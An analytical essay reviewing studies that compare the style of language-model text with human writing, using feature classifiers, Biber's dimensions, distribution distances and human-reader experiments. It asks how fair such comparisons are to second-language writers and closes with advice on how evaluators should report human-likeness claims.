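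Combining the features works better. A classifier using all 66 sorted texts by seven possible sources, the human authors and the six models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, and most of its errors were between closely related models. It classified only 4.2% of model texts as human, but 9.8% of human texts as model-written.

Who wrote that tenth of the human texts matters a lot here, but the study sorts human texts by genre and includes no information about the writers' first language or proficiency. The academic articles probably include many by second-language authors, though nobody has checked whether the classifier made more mistakes with them.

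The profile also depends on the model and genre. The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at rates close to people's, so the strongest differences seem to come from instruction tuning. When Reinhart and colleagues tried their classifiers on research abstracts by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell sharply, and the classifiers trained on base models did no better than guessing.

Word choice is another feature that can be within the human range for one genre and far outside it for another. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations, at 155 times the human rate. People use the word mostly in fiction, and it looks odd in a news report or an academic article.

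Second-language English tends to rely on verbs, so the noun-heavy style of instruction-tuned models should be further from learners' writing than from formal native prose. But a classifier could also tell native from non-native speeches in the European Parliament, so a classifier's success at detecting machine text doesn't show that the text is inhuman.

To support the reply, researchers need to show that models differ from people more than groups of people differ from one another. The exam essays showed this for vocabulary, since classifiers could tell ChatGPT from people but could not tell first-language writers from second-language writers. No comparable result exists for grammar.

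### The stylistic benchmark of 2025

Counting features one by one produces long lists, so linguists often use the six dimensions that Biber published in 1988. Biber counted 67 features in texts from 23 registers and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which features rise and fall together. For example, texts that use "you" often also tend to have many present-tense verbs and verbs such as "believe". These and other features form a dimension that runs from involved writing, like a chat between friends, to informational writing, like an encyclopedia. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its features.

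The other dimensions include how narrative a text is and whether it refers to things explicitly or depends on the situation ("put it over there"). These scores are easier to interpret than a classifier's label because they show which way a model's style has moved.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used the dimensions to rank 16 models in various settings. As in Reinhart and colleagues' study, the models continued human texts after the first 500 words. The researchers then compared the continuation with the real one:

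score = average difference from the human continuation / standard error of the differences between the two parts of the human texts

The denominator is included because people also change style within a text. In the English texts, the later parts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the openings.

Most models made English texts more informational and their references more explicit. They matched how narrative the human texts were fairly closely. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human authors, with an overall shift about as large as the one between the two parts of the human texts. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect, but giving GPT-3.5 Turbo ChatGPT's long system prompt changed its style considerably.

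In Czech, even the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored nearly 40, a score few models exceeded in English. The researchers conclude that models imitate Czech style less well than English. That is plausible, but the scores make the comparison look more precise than it is. Because the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, four times as many texts would double the score for the same shift in style. The scores for the two languages also use different sets of dimensions.

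An average shift can also make a model look more human-like than it is. If one human text scores −10 on a dimension and another +10, a model that scores 0 both times has an average shift of zero, although it has imitated neither text. The researchers recognise that an unusually uniform set of continuations would also be a failure, but their ranking doesn't penalise it. Their plots of individual texts do show, for instance, that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 produced a cluster of continuations with almost identical scores, whatever the originals were like.

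### The register-aware framework of 2026

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, by Björn Nieth and colleagues, deals with this problem by comparing whole distributions. A distribution here is the pattern of all the texts' feature values, including how widely they spread. The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and in words its formula is:

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

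Similarity is 1 for two texts with identical features and falls towards 0 as their features become more different. If the model's texts have the same distribution of features as the human ones, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Suppose two human texts score −1 and +1 on a single feature, and two model texts both score 0. With a common formula for similarity, texts one unit apart have a similarity of 0.61 and texts two units apart 0.14. The average similarity is 0.57 among the human texts (counting each text's similarity to itself), 1 among the model texts, and 0.61 between human and model texts. MMD² is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or 0.35. Both groups have the same average score, but MMD² is above zero because the model texts are more alike than the human texts.

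Nieth and colleagues applied this to all 67 of Biber's features at once. Seven openly available models wrote texts in five registers, and each sample contained 600 texts. The models received a description of the situation, such as a story prompt from an online forum, but no human text to continue. This task is harder than continuing a text in someone else's style, and closer to how most people use a chatbot.

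Two random samples of human texts from the same register almost always had an MMD² below about 0.0025. Every model was further than that from the human texts in every register. The gap was many times larger for spoken conversation than for how-to articles. Qwen 3 models came closest to the human texts in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. Showing the models one to three human examples usually narrowed the gap only a little.

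The threshold of 0.0025 comes from splitting one human corpus at random, so it measures how much people in the same group differ by chance, but not how much groups differ from each other. If researchers compared 600 essays by native speakers with 600 by B1 learners, the distance would very probably exceed 0.0025 too, and the learners would fail the test for human-like writing. Adding that comparison to the framework would let researchers see whether models are further from each human group than the groups are from one another.

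None of the three feature studies made it, as the table shows.

| Study | Human texts | Groups left out or not identified |
|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and colleagues | Articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts in English | Second-language writers not identified; no separate learner or plain-language texts |
| Milička and colleagues (benchmark) | Published British English; original written Czech | No learner texts; translations into Czech excluded |
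| Nieth and colleagues | British conversation, research papers, how-to articles, forum stories and BBC news | Second-language writers not identified; no learner corpus or texts written to plain-language guidelines |

### How well readers can tell

Most people are bad at recognising machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-descriptions and were right only 50% to 52% of the time. If "human-like" means that most people can't tell the text from human writing, model text became human-like years ago.

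In Russell and colleagues' study, frequent users of language models identified machine-written text far better than inexperienced readers did. The study used 300 articles, half by journalists and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. The five frequent users had no special training, but their majority vote was wrong about only one article, a machine-written one that they took for human. The four inexperienced readers, who judged only the first 60 articles, labeled 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

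Voting hides large differences between the five readers. One caught only 5 of the 30 articles that o1-pro wrote without special instructions and none of the 30 written to avoid detection, mainly because this reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another flagged 9 of 30 human articles in one batch. A teacher who reads a lot of ChatGPT's output is like one of these readers, but without the other four to outvote a mistake.

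The study also provides little evidence about second-language writers. All the annotators were native speakers of English, and the human articles were professionally edited journalism. As a group, the annotators flagged none of the 150 human articles as machine-written, but the true rate of false accusations for this kind of text could still be as high as about 2%. When individual annotators flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically words such as "delve" and "crucial". Someone who learned ornate English at school could easily use both words.

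Practice with feedback helps people tell machine text from human text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who were not. Participants without feedback were least accurate at the highest level of confidence, where they were wrong more often than right.

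Participants without feedback also tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when the human passage was the easier one for them. With feedback, the odds were about three times as high. If readers judge second-language prose in the same way, they could mistake an awkward but honest essay for machine text.

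Teachers of English seem to make the opposite assumption. In *Who wrote this essay*, lecturers treated errors as a sign of a second-language student, and accurate grammar and sophisticated language as signs of AI. Milička and colleagues describe another study in which teachers judged essays by learners of English. Experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but could not classify weak ones correctly, apparently because they didn't expect AI to write badly. This evidence suggests that teachers are most likely to mistake a second-language writer's work for AI text when it is well written.

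Suspicion of AI use can harm writers even when nobody accuses them. In three experiments, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024, *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*) asked people to assess mock freelance writers. Participants gave lower ratings to the writing of freelancers they suspected of using AI and were less willing to hire them. The experiments also found some evidence that certain demographic groups fared worse. They do not settle whether second-language prose itself attracts suspicion, and the three annotators of American school essays judged too few texts to settle it either.

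### A perfect imitation of a B1 learner

If a model wrote exactly as a B1 learner does, with the same safe vocabulary, wrong verb endings and unfinished sentences, would its text be human-like?

Developers are already trying to make models write like people learning English. *StudentSim* (2026) trains models on about 1.18 million English essays by roughly 174,000 online students. Given a student's nationality, level and task, the model learns to produce the essay the student actually wrote, including the errors. In a simpler trial, *Non-Nativeness in AI-Generated Writing*, ChatGPT wrote as a non-native speaker under 17 different conditions. An English instructor who did not know the source suspected AI in only one essay, which was set at a fairly advanced level. One instructor is too few to generalise from, but the result fits the idea that teachers don't expect machines to make mistakes.

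Language models are probably still some way from imitating individual writers perfectly. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews meant to match the styles of particular people, but each model's reviews still formed a recognisable cluster.

If a model did succeed, readers could not tell its essay from a real learner's. Many teachers would be surer that a person wrote it than they would be about a C2 student's flawless essay.

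A detector would flag the imitations exactly as often as it flags real B1 essays. If it caught 60% of the imitations, it would also wrongly flag 60% of real learners' essays. The imitations' pass rate would therefore depend on how the detector handles learners' writing and would not measure anything about the model.

If a model wrote an essay at B1 level, its features would fall within the human range when compared with learners' B1 essays, but outside it when compared with newspaper articles. A real learner's essay would get the same two results, so a researcher who concludes from the newspaper comparison that the model is not human-like would have to conclude the same about the learner.

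Saying that a model writes like a B1 learner leaves open whether it imitates one learner or B1 learners in general, and this affects how much its texts vary. Suppose it imitates a single student who writes "informations" and begins every paragraph with "Firstly". Thirty of its essays would vary as much as thirty essays by that student, but far less than essays by a class of thirty students with different first languages and favourite phrases. To match the class, the model would have to reproduce the differences between students as well as their typical mistakes.

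Because we are assuming that the imitation and the human text are the same, no measurement of the text could show that the imitation is not human-like. Some people will still feel that it isn't, because the model did not struggle to remember a verb ending, and that is a reasonable view of the writer.

### What an evaluator should state

Anyone who says model text is or isn't human-like should specify which people it was compared with. "Humans" is too vague when the sample consists of BBC journalists or paid volunteers. The description should include the writers' first language and proficiency, or a statement that these are unknown.

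The register matters just as much, because models rank differently in conversation and academic prose. The features measured matter too, since a model can have a human range of vocabulary but use an unusual number of participial clauses. If readers or detectors judge the text, the evaluator should also describe them and report how often they mistake human text for a machine's. Finally, the evaluator should specify whether the claim concerns single texts or a set and, for a set, how its variety compares with that of texts by different people doing the same task.

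The claim that "Qwen 3 writes human-like news" leaves all of this out. A more useful version of the 2026 result would be: "We compared samples of 600 news texts of about 400 tokens each on 67 grammatical and lexical features. Qwen 3 was closer to BBC articles than the other models tested were, but further from them than two random samples of BBC articles are from each other. We did not compare Qwen 3 with second-language or plain-language writers."
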